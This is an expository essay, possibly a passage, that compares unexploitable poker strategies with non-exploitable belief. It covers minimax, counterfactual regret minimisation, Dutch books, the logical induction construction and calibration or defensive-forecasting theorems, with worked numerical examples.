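# Unexploitable poker play and non-exploitable belief: where the analogy breaks down

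## Two meanings of being unexploitable

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much they stand to lose against the opponent best able to beat them. Researchers who write poker programs report it as a score. The lower a program's score, the less any opponent can win from it, and a program that scores zero is unexploitable. Philosophers and computer scientists apply a similar idea to belief. They treat a person's probabilities as betting odds, and consider them defective if a clever bettor could use those odds to take the person's money for certain. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extended this idea to reasoning about mathematics. Under its theory, a reasoner does well if no efficient betting program can win unlimited money from the reasoner's probabilities.

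Both ideas go back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Poker was one of its central examples, as Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* recounts. The book also defends a theory of rational choice on the ground that people who violate it can be exploited, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace part of their approach to the book. Poker programs have since become very strong. Whether their success also supports unexploitable belief depends on how much the two standards share.

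### Exploitability in games

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. In a poker game with only a jack, a queen and a king, a player holding the queen cannot tell which of the other two cards the opponent has, so the strategy must prescribe the same behaviour in both cases. Situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and a strategy assigns a probability to each available action at every information set. For example, it might assign 70% to raising and 30% to calling with a particular hand after a particular sequence of bets.

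Two-player poker is a zero-sum game because whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every fixed strategy has a best response, which is the strategy that wins the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium, and each player's expected result is the same in all of them. This result is called the value of the game.

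The value need not be zero. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, computed a nearly perfect strategy for the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They found that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g to the dealer, where mbb/g stands for thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per game. Someone who sits opposite the dealer and loses 88 mbb/g on average may therefore be playing without a flaw. For this reason game theorists measure losses from the value of the game and not from zero:

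exploitability = value of the game − expected result against the worst-case opponent

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates how exploitability is calculated. If a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the value of the game is 0, and in equilibrium each player throws each shape a third of the time. Suppose a player instead throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always throws paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, and so wins 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game on average. Always throwing rock would break even, and always throwing scissors would lose 0.1 per game. No mix of the three can do better than the best of them, so paper is a best response, and the 40/30/30 strategy has an exploitability of 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1.

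The worst-case opponent in this calculation knows the strategy's probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, but not which shape will come next. Its reply, always throwing paper, is tailored to this strategy. Always throwing paper is itself a terrible strategy, with an exploitability of 1, because a player who always throws scissors beats it every time.

Poker has the same circularity. Plus Magazine describes a small game in which John holds a king and Tom holds either an ace or a queen. If Tom always bluffs with the queen, John should call. Once John always calls, Tom should stop bluffing and collect an extra pound whenever he has the ace. John should then stop calling, and bluffing becomes profitable again. The cycle ends only when both players randomise in the right proportions, so that neither can gain from knowing the other's plan.

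Exploitability can be computed even when nobody knows a large poker game's exact value. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) sets out a simple method, in which the players swap seats. Over a pair of games, one in each seat, the dealer's advantage cancels and the value is zero, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how large that advantage is. Suppose that, against a best response, a program wins 80 mbb/g as dealer and loses 95 mbb/g in the other seat. The opponent gains 15 over the pair, so the program's average exploitability is 7.5 mbb/g.

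### Dutch books

For beliefs, the basic notion of exploitability is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain. They would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If a bookie sells them both tickets, they pay $1.20 and lose 20 cents whether or not it rains, because exactly one ticket pays out. If both probabilities were 40% instead, the bookie could buy both tickets from them for 80 cents and collect the dollar.

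Only probabilities that add up to exactly one avoid a Dutch book. More generally, degrees of belief expose their holder to a Dutch book if and only if they break the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists these axioms: no probability is negative, a tautology has probability one, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued from Dutch books to these axioms in the 1920s and 1930s.

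Even a careful person cannot meet this standard, because no one can work out every logical consequence of what they know. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit will sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%. But the digit is the same in every possible world, so a bookie who has computed it cannot lose. The bookie can take a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and buy it at 10 cents if the digit is a 7 or sell it at 10 cents if it is not. Someone short of time cannot avoid this by obeying the probability axioms, because obeying them is what they lack the time to do. If the claim is true, it follows logically from "1+1=2", and a consequence must be at least as probable as what it follows from. A coherent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of "1+1=2".

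A reasoner must therefore know all the logical consequences of its beliefs to be safe from every Dutch book. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the classical standard implausibly strong. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. However long a program has spent working out the consequences of its beliefs, someone who has explored different consequences may be able to make a Dutch book against it.

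### The logical induction criterion

Ian Hacking in 1967, and later Eells, wanted a weaker version of the Dutch book standard that a limited reasoner could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookie. A scheme for taking the reasoner's money counts against the reasoner only if an efficient algorithm could have produced it. They need four definitions to make this precise.

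A market is the reasoner's beliefs, written as a list of prices for each day. Formally, it is a computable sequence of these lists, each of which gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A price of 0.75 means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% and will buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents. A share is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

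A deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences. Each day's list is finite and contains the previous day's list. In the standard example, the list for day *n* holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner's task is to put high prices on sentences long before they appear on the list.

A trader is a program that bets each day at the reasoner's current prices. On one day it might buy four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Its orders may depend on the whole history of prices, but only continuously, so an arbitrarily small change in price cannot make it jump from buying to selling. The trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders for day *n* grows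 no faster than a polynomial in *n*.

To define exploitation, we must value the trader's shares. Most sentences on the market have no proof yet, so the shares have no settled worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every world not yet ruled out. A world is an assignment of true or false to all sentences. It survives on day *n* if it makes all the sentences proved so far true and respects the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each surviving world gives a value for the trader's net holdings, including cash. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all surviving worlds, have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit.

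Their example is a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, all of which it would lose in a world where "1+1=2" is false. The proof rules out such worlds, so from day 10 every share is worth a dollar and the trader has gained 50 cents on each. Its total gain is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss never exceeds $4.50 while its gain grows without limit.

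If the reasoner instead raises the price to a dollar on day 1,000 and keeps it there, the trader holds 999 cheap shares, has made 499.50 dollars, and makes nothing more from this pattern of trading. The reasoner has lost real money, but the loss is finite, so it is not exploitation.

A trader can also exploit a market without ever buying a sentence that gets proved. For example, there may be a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, even though neither is provable. If a trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, the total cost is 5 dollars. Once that proof appears, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every surviving world. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

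A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, so a program can satisfy this weaker standard.

### Reasoners without a true model

A standard like this also appeals outside mathematics because the usual account of learning has a problem. A Bayesian reasoner assigns prior probabilities to a set of hypotheses about its environment and updates them as evidence comes in. Theorems about how well this works commonly assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses and has a positive prior probability. Game theorists call this a prior with a grain of truth. Non-realizability means that the true environment is not among the hypotheses the reasoner can represent.

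Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is the normal condition of any reasoner that is part of its world. Such a reasoner is smaller than its environment. A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the reasoner, which alone would fill its memory. Other reasoners make the problem harder. If two players each try to predict the other by simulation, each simulation contains another, and neither finishes.

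Without realizability, Bayesian learning can go badly wrong. Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 70% of the time, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "70%" by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same factor. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the reasoner holds odds of about 4,800 to one that the coin favours heads, and it is equally sure of the opposite whenever tails are ten ahead. If the tossing never stops, the reasoner will keep swinging between these two conclusions forever. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the possible failures, together with miscalibrated probabilities, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and mistaken conclusions about causes.

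One guarantee still holds. If we score the reasoner and each of its hypotheses by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the reasoner's score never falls below any hypothesis's score by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior probability. This helps little in the coin example, since both hypotheses are wrong. But it is a different kind of guarantee, because it compares the reasoner with its hypotheses and assumes nothing about the coin.

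Mathematics is an especially hard case. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich theory, so a computable prior over mathematical claims contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant report that conditioning such a prior on one proved theorem after another makes its probabilities swing wildly.

A reasoner in this position can reasonably aim to get the environment right in the end if its prior has a grain of truth, meaning that the prior includes the true environment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then ensures that the reasoner's predictions come to match the environment. But the essay also points out that nobody who writes down a prior can guarantee that it includes the truth, because they don't know the truth. This is why there is interest in standards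 that compare a reasoner's performance with that of rivals, bettors or adversaries, without referring to a true model.

Several research traditions have taken this approach. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* describes someone who bets on horses after seeing how other people bet. With a suitable algorithm, this person does almost as well over many races as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them and an adversary arranges the results. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that treat prediction as a game played round by round. The forecaster corrects past mistakes and has a guarantee that holds whatever outcomes occur. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for reasoners whose hypotheses are incomplete, goes further and adds an explicit opponent. As *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes it,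 the learner acts as if a deity named Murphy controlled the environment and wanted the learner to lose as much as possible.

Such caution can slow learning. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a decision-maker who does not trust any precise model of how the data arise and updates to keep worst-case regret small. If the true process is fixed and at least slightly informative, this decision-maker still learns the truth eventually, but at a slower than exponential rate, and tends to underreact to the evidence.

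Not everyone accepts that realizability is a lost cause, either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to restore the grain of truth by building classes of hypotheses rich enough to contain the agents that use them. The construction relies on oracles, idealised devices that answer questions no ordinary program can answer. This makes it less useful to a reasoner short of computing time, a complaint Demski and Garrabrant also make about earlier agents of this type. Stucchio raises a more basic objection in *Adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, a reply to the essay on frequentist statistics. He argues that working out how to defeat an omniscient adversary is game theory and has no place in an argument about statistics. If that is right, a reasoner that is merely ignorant has no special reason to act as if it faced an enemy.

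### From poker to belief

The inference under test can now be put in three steps.

1. Programs that minimise their worst-case loss came to play poker very well.
2. A reasoner without a true model of its environment also faces possible exploitation, for instance by someone who has computed more.
3. So non-exploitability is a good standard for that reasoner's beliefs.

This is an argument from analogy. If low exploitability helps in poker because of something specific to poker, step 3 could be false even if steps 1 and 2 are true. Step 3 could also be true for reasons unrelated to poker.

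Garrabrant and colleagues argue from Dutch books and stock markets, so their case does not depend on the poker analogy. They say that if a reasoner's prices kept ignoring a pattern among mathematical truths that an efficient method could spot, a trader could use that method to exploit the prices. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect any such pattern. The researchers also collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a good reasoner about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, being computable and being hard to run a Dutch book against, and proved that ten more follow.

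None of the following works derives a standard for belief from the low exploitability of poker programs. Bowling and colleagues come close when they remark that algorithms like theirs have been used to make robust decisions in settings with "no apparent adversary", and they mention medical decision support as a possible application. But they are discussing how to choose actions, not what makes a probability reasonable. The philosopher Robert Northcott, in *Is there a perfect system for winning at poker?*, connects the search for an unbeatable system with questions in the philosophy of science. *Poker is a bad game for teaching epistemics*, by a former employee of the trading firm Jane Street, argues that poker is a poor way to train people to reason well, because players seldom see the cards that would tell them whether they were right for the right reasons.

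The closest links between the two meanings are mathematical. *Dutch Books and Combinatorial Games* (2009) derives a Dutch book theorem from the existence of an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. In a version with ordinary money, Alice has declared a set of bets acceptable. One player picks a bet from the set, trying to make Alice lose, and the other picks the outcome, trying to make her win. If the value of this game is negative for Alice, some mixture of the bets loses money whatever the outcome, which is a Dutch book. If the value is not negative, there are probabilities for the outcomes under which every bet is acceptable.

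In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) applied the axiom behind the Dutch book argument, that a rational person leaves no opportunity for riskless profit, to the players of a game jointly. The result was correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on signals from a common source, as drivers act on a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring the signal. In a later book, Nau (2025) concludes that correlated equilibrium, rather than Nash equilibrium, is the fundamental concept. The difference hardly matters for two-player poker, because in a two-player zero-sum game every correlated equilibrium gives each player the same expected payoff as a Nash equilibrium. It can matter a good deal in other games, and a believer's dealings with the world are rarely a two-player zero-sum game.

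That is already a hint of trouble for the analogy. There are four places where it might break.

When a poker hand ends, the rules determine exactly what each player has won. Shares in a mathematical sentence have a value only relative to a deductive process, and someone has to choose the theory behind that process. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a later market-based proposal with its own inexploitability theorem, objects that logical induction cannot explain why we should trust one formal theory over another. Beliefs about the economy or next year's election lack even a deductive process to determine what bets on them should pay.

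The worst-case opponent in poker can use any strategy, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the strategy it faces. But there is only one such opponent, and it can win only what the other player loses. The logical induction criterion covers infinitely many traders at once, but only efficient ones. It does not prevent a trader with more computing time from winning without limit.

The two meanings differ in time horizon. The rock-lover in the example above loses an average of 0.1 per game from the first game, and this loss immediately counts towards its exploitability. A reasoner could price "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days, lose half a million dollars to a single trader, and still meet the logical induction criterion if its later prices are sound.

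Exploitability in poker comes in degrees. The strategy of Bowling and colleagues has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a human lifetime of play. For larger forms of poker, researchers often solve an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar hands or allows only a few bet sizes, and hope that the solution carries over to the real game. The logical induction criterion has no degrees, because a market meets it only if no efficient trader exploits that market. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm impractical, so any forecaster that people actually run will at best resemble a logical inductor, and the criterion doesn't measure how closely.

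## How each kind of unexploitability is proved possible

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy with zero exploitability. The 2016 proof that logical inductors exist works by turning a market with infinitely many bettors and no final settling of accounts into something close to a two-player game.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose Ann hides either one pound in her left hand or three pounds in her right, and Bob picks a hand and keeps whatever he finds. If Ann has to announce her choice in advance, she loses at least a pound. If Bob has to announce his, Ann uses the other hand and he wins nothing, so the order of play makes a difference of a pound.

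Randomising removes the difference. If Ann uses her left hand three times in four, Bob wins 0.75 × £1 = 75p on average by picking left and 0.25 × £3 = 75p by picking right. Even if she tells him these odds, he cannot average more than 75p. If Bob announces that he will pick left three times in four, he averages 75p wherever Ann hides the money. The value of the game to Bob is 75p, and neither player loses anything by announcing their odds first.

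Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that this happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

Here x and y are the two players' randomised strategies, and u(x, y) is the first player's average winnings. The left side is the most the first player can secure by announcing a strategy and letting the opponent reply. The right side is what the first player gets when the opponent announces first. Both equal the value of the game, so a strategy that achieves the maximum on the left has zero exploitability. Poker qualifies because a hand can unfold in only finitely many ways, so each player has finitely many complete plans.

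A large game has too many of those plans to list, so researchers usually look for the strategy by regret minimisation. A player's regret is how much more the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight and played throughout, would have won. One simple rule is to choose each action with a probability proportional to its accumulated regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors opens with rock and loses 1 to paper. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The program next plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Under this rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent. The poker version, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps separate regrets for every information set. Bowling and colleagues used a variant of it to solve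 limit hold'em.

Suppose two such programs play each other until each has an average regret of at most ε, a small number. If program A has won an average of w per round, program B has won −w. Because A's regret is at most ε, no strategy wins more than w + ε against B's average strategy, so the value of the game to A is at most w + ε. Because B's regret is at most ε, no strategy wins more than −w + ε against A's average strategy, so A's average strategy wins at least w − ε against any opponent. The exploitability of A's average strategy is therefore at most 2ε, and the same reasoning applies to B. As the regrets shrink, the two average strategies approach equilibrium, but the strategies the programs use at any given moment may keep cycling, much as John and Tom did with their bluffs and calls.

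### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues cannot apply the minimax theorem directly, because a logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader at once. Their algorithm merges all the traders into one and then finds prices at which this combined trader makes almost no money. It has three parts, named Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

The proof for non-exploitable belief begins with a list of traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. Each day, a program may run only for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if it has not produced a valid order by then, it trades nothing. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears at least once.

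Budgeter limits a trader's losses to a budget of *b* dollars. Each day it values the trader's holdings in every world that the proofs have not ruled out. If the trader has already lost its whole budget in one of these worlds, Budgeter stops it from trading again. Otherwise, it scales down the day's trade if necessary to keep the total loss within budget in every surviving world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is $3 down in its worst surviving world, and today's trade would lose another $4 there. Only $2 of the budget remains, so Budgeter halves the trade. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so with a large enough budget Budgeter never changes its trades.

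TradingFirm is a weighted sum of all the traders, each included once for every whole-dollar budget. Trader *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so only finitely many traders are active on any given day. There are still infinitely many budgets, but on day *n* those above a certain size don't restrict any trader, because no trader could have lost that much by then. The algorithm can therefore compute the whole sum.

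The weights also limit what the firm can lose. If every trader lost its entire budget, the firm would lose $2, the sum of *b* × 2^(−k−b) over all traders and budgets. Its possible gain has no limit. The tenth trader with a budget of $5, for example, has a weight of 2^(−15), or 1/32,768, so the firm gains a dollar for every $32,768 that this trader gains. All the other traders together cannot cost the firm more than $2. If this trader's gains grow without limit, so do the firm's, and missing the trader's first few days makes only a finite difference. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

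MarketMaker then sets the day's prices using the firm's trading strategy, a rule that specifies an order for every possible list of prices. To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping the result between zero and one dollar. Because the adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for one dollar or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit whether the sentence is true or false.

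For example, take a market with a single sentence. If the firm would order 3 − 4p shares at a price of p dollars, it buys below 75 cents and sells above, so the price settles at 75 cents and the firm trades nothing. If it would order 2 − p shares, it buys at any price up to a dollar, so the price rises to a dollar and the firm buys one share that can never be worth more than it paid.

The exact fixed point may be impossible to write down, so on day *n* MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is one dollar. If some efficient trader exploited these prices, the firm's gain would grow without bound. So no efficient trader exploits them, and the market is a logical inductor.

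MarketMaker does not use the list of proved sentences. Its daily bound holds in every world, including those the proofs have already eliminated. The proofs influence the prices only through Budgeter, which lets a trader make larger bets when a proof eliminates the worlds in which that trader would have lost money, and stops a trader that has lost its budget in a surviving world. Prices come to reflect mathematical truth because the traders that correctly predicted what would be proved have more money left to bet.

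### Many traders, one opponent

The number of opponents is a weaker difference between poker and logical induction than it looks. TradingFirm combines the traders into one, so MarketMaker has only one opponent to contain. In poker, a strategy that concedes only the value of the game to its best response, the worst-case opponent, concedes no more than that to anyone else.

The merging step is older than logical induction. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, study a game in which a sceptic bets against a forecaster's probabilities. A sceptic who divides the starting money between two betting strategies becomes infinitely rich whenever either of them would. The same holds for a countably infinite collection of strategies, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Vovk and Shafer cite the mathematician Abraham Wald's observation that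 a formal language has only countably many sentences, so it can express only countably many strategies. They also warn against overstating this result, because the combined strategy's money grows more slowly than that of its most successful member.

Logical induction has the same drawback. The firm gains less than $1 in total, and the other traders can cost it at most $2, so the tenth trader with a budget of $5 may gain up to 3 × 32,768 dollars, or about $98,000, without contradicting the proof. Traders further down the list may gain far more. The guarantee of an equilibrium strategy in poker involves no such ranking and is equally strong against all opponents.

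### Continuity and randomisation

The two proofs differ more seriously in what they require of the opponent. An unexploitable poker player can announce a randomised strategy and let the opponent reply in any way. The opponent's best reply may change abruptly. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to someone who throws rock slightly too often is always to throw paper, but if that person starts to throw paper slightly too often, it becomes always to throw scissors. MarketMaker could not limit the gains of an opponent that reacted to prices this abruptly, because it sets prices only after receiving the firm's rule, and that rule has to be continuous.

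Garrabrant and colleagues show why with a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. At 49 cents the sentence is true, so a share is worth a dollar and a buyer gains 51 cents. At 50 cents or more the sentence is false, so a seller keeps the whole price. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would gain at least 50 cents per share. With a new sentence of this kind every day, it would exploit any market.

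A continuous trader cannot do this. It might buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51 cents, but its order must change continuously between those prices, so at some price in between it orders nothing. If that price is 50 cents, MarketMaker sets the price at 50 cents. The sentence is then false, but the trader gains nothing because it has sold no shares.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that if a logical inductor prices a long series of such sentences, each true exactly when its price on a certain day is below 80 cents, the prices on those days converge to 80 cents. They get so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on, and to any such trader the sentences look about 80% likely to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, the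 person will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Confidence that the claim is true makes it false, and vice versa, so the person's probability is pushed towards 80%.

In poker, continuity comes from randomisation. A player's average winnings change smoothly with the probabilities of the different moves, even where the best reply jumps. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, studies a game between a forecaster and a sceptic and shows that the forecaster can contain any sceptic whose bets vary continuously with the forecast, without randomising. Randomising lets the forecaster also contain sceptics whose bets jump. Vovk derives this second result from the first by smoothing out the jumps. When there are two possible outcomes, the forecaster only has to choose at random between two forecasts, which can be as close together as desired.

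Suppose, for example, that a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%, and that the outcome doesn't depend on how the coin lands. A ticket pays one dollar if the event happens, and its price is set by the forecast. A sceptic buys a ticket if the price is 49.9 cents and sells one if it is 50.1 cents. Whether or not the event happens, the sceptic has an even chance of gaining 50.1 cents or losing 49.9 cents. The average gain is a tenth of a cent, compared with the 50 cents that the trader could count on in the example of the self-referring sentence. The forecaster can reduce this average further by bringing the two forecasts closer together.

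This only works if the outcome cannot depend on the coin. The self-referring sentence depends on the price the market posts, so tossing a coin before posting it would not help. A logical inductor is also a deterministic program, so anyone with enough computing time could work out its prices in advance. Unlike a poker player, who stays safe by concealing the next move, it conceals nothing and relies on a restriction on the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues do suggest a variant closer to poker, in which traders cannot see the prices and can only draw random truth values with probabilities set by the prices.

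### Forecasters who know nothing

If a program can be unexploitable by construction, it is unclear how much its success reveals about what it knows. Research on weather forecasters has made this question precise. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. The calibration score is the average, over all days, of the squared gap between the day's forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. Someone who forecasts 70% every day in a place where it rains half the time has a score of (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04.

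No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated in every possible climate. Philip Dawid described one in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so low forecasts are always too low and high forecasts always too high. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature and shows that a forecaster who randomises can be almost certain of becoming calibrated whatever the weather does, even if Nature adapts to the forecaster's past behaviour. The usual model lets Nature see everything except the random draw (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*).

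Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof from the minimax theorem. The proof fixes the number of days and allows only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, so both sides have finitely many plans. For ten days of forecasts in steps of 10%, the forecaster has 11^1,023 of them. If Nature had to announce the probabilities with which it will choose the weather, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest permitted forecast and achieve a score close to zero over a long enough period. By the minimax theorem, some randomised strategy does as well on average without the announcement or any knowledge of meteorology.

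Calibration alone is an easy test to pass. If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, while forecasts that alternate between 10% and 90% are not, though they are far more informative. A stricter examiner could check calibration separately on selected days, but this can still miss a simple pattern. If two dry days always alternate with two rainy days, a constant 50% passes on the odd days and on the even days, but fails on the days that follow two dry ones. Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still pass when more checks are added. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomising forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks, including every check that a computer could carry out.

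Vovk and Shafer extended the result to tests in the form of bets. A sceptic starts with a dollar, bets at the forecaster's odds, and may never risk going into debt. The forecaster fails if the sceptic becomes infinitely rich. These tests cover calibration and also finer statistical laws, such as how quickly averages should converge. Vovk and Shafer proved that a randomising forecaster passes with probability one if the sceptic announces each day's betting rule before the forecast and Nature doesn't know the forecast when it chooses the outcome. If the sceptic and Nature can both see the forecast and work together, they can double the sceptic's money every day. The sceptic bets on rain when the forecast is below 50% and against it otherwise, and Nature makes each bet win.

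A forecaster needs no randomness if the sceptic's bets vary continuously with the price. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer prove this in three lines in *Defensive Forecasting*. Each day the sceptic announces how many one-dollar tickets on rain they would buy or sell at each price. The forecaster announces a price at which the sceptic would trade nothing, if there is one. If the sceptic would buy at every price, the forecaster says 100%, and if the sceptic would sell at every price, 0%. The sceptic's money never grows, whether or not it rains. This is MarketMaker's method applied to a single sentence. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* proves a version for many quantities at once, and Vovk traces the idea to work by Leonid Levin in 1976.

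A forecaster can succeed in this sense and still give useless forecasts. Vovk and colleagues consider a sceptic who tests only whether forecasts are right on average. The forecaster can pass by saying 100% whenever the number of rainy days so far is greater than the sum of the past forecasts, and 0% whenever it is smaller. The two totals then never differ by more than one. When the sceptic also checked calibration near each value of the forecast, the same method gave sensible results. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on past frequencies. When 1,000 zeros followed, its forecasts dropped fairly quickly.

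Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a much more general theorem, which covers any test with the following features:

- It gives a verdict of pass or fail after a fixed number of days.
- It uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.
- It almost never fails an honest expert. Whatever process produces the weather, someone who announces the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

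For every such test, some randomised forecasting method passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. Nature gains nothing by randomising, because a lottery over several weather processes is itself a weather process, and a forecaster who knew that process could announce its probabilities and pass. Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem then provides a method that works without this knowledge. The forecaster has to know the test, but keeping it secret does not help much, because a forecaster who is unsure which of several good tests to expect can prepare for a random mixture of them, which is also a good test. Eran Shmaya later proved that an ignorant expert can match a true one on every Borel test, a class that includes practically any way someone might want to compare one expert's predictions with the outcomes.

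These theorems weaken the case for treating unexploitability as a sign of knowledge. A forecaster who never loses to a given sceptic may know a great deal about the sceptic's method and nothing about the weather. As Foster and Vohra point out, even passing every check that a computer could make ensures that the forecasts will at some distant date fit the past, but not that they will fit the future.

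But the more a sceptic can use, the more the forecaster has to take into account. Vovk and colleagues note that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information, and that letting the sceptic's bets depend on that information corrects this. If falling air pressure predicts rain and the sceptic has a barometer, a forecaster who ignores air pressure will lose money. Logical induction gives the traders every efficient method, so its prices have to reflect any pattern that such a method can spot. The knowledge in the prices comes from the traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm finds it by brute force, going through all the efficient methods in turn. A logical inductor's unexploitability is therefore evidence that its prices eventually reflect whatever efficient traders could have used against them, but not evidence of any deeper understanding.

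Some tests do separate experts from ignorant forecasters. Foster and Vohra's survey describes one by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that compares two forecasters and identifies the informed one, provided one of them knows the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither does, both can produce false forecasts that pass such comparisons. Other tests also examine what a forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently, but they can take an extremely long time to expose an impostor.

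Sandroni's theorem places no limit on how much the ignorant forecaster can compute, and the forecaster may have to compute far more than the test does. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a fast test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its supposed factors. The test fails any forecaster who does not give a high probability to correct factors when they appear. Passing it without knowing the process would require factoring large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists think ordinary computers cannot do. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm likewise has to compute far more than any of its traders. It has to run more and more of them each day and then search for prices that leave them almost nothing to gain, which takes much longer than any trader is allowed to take to choose a trade.

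## What the proofs guarantee, and when

A poker strategy's exploitability depends only on the strategy itself, and anyone with the full table of its probabilities can in principle calculate it. The logical induction criterion applies to an infinite sequence of prices as a whole, so it is hard to say what the theory guarantees about the probabilities a reasoner holds on any particular day.

### No finite record counts

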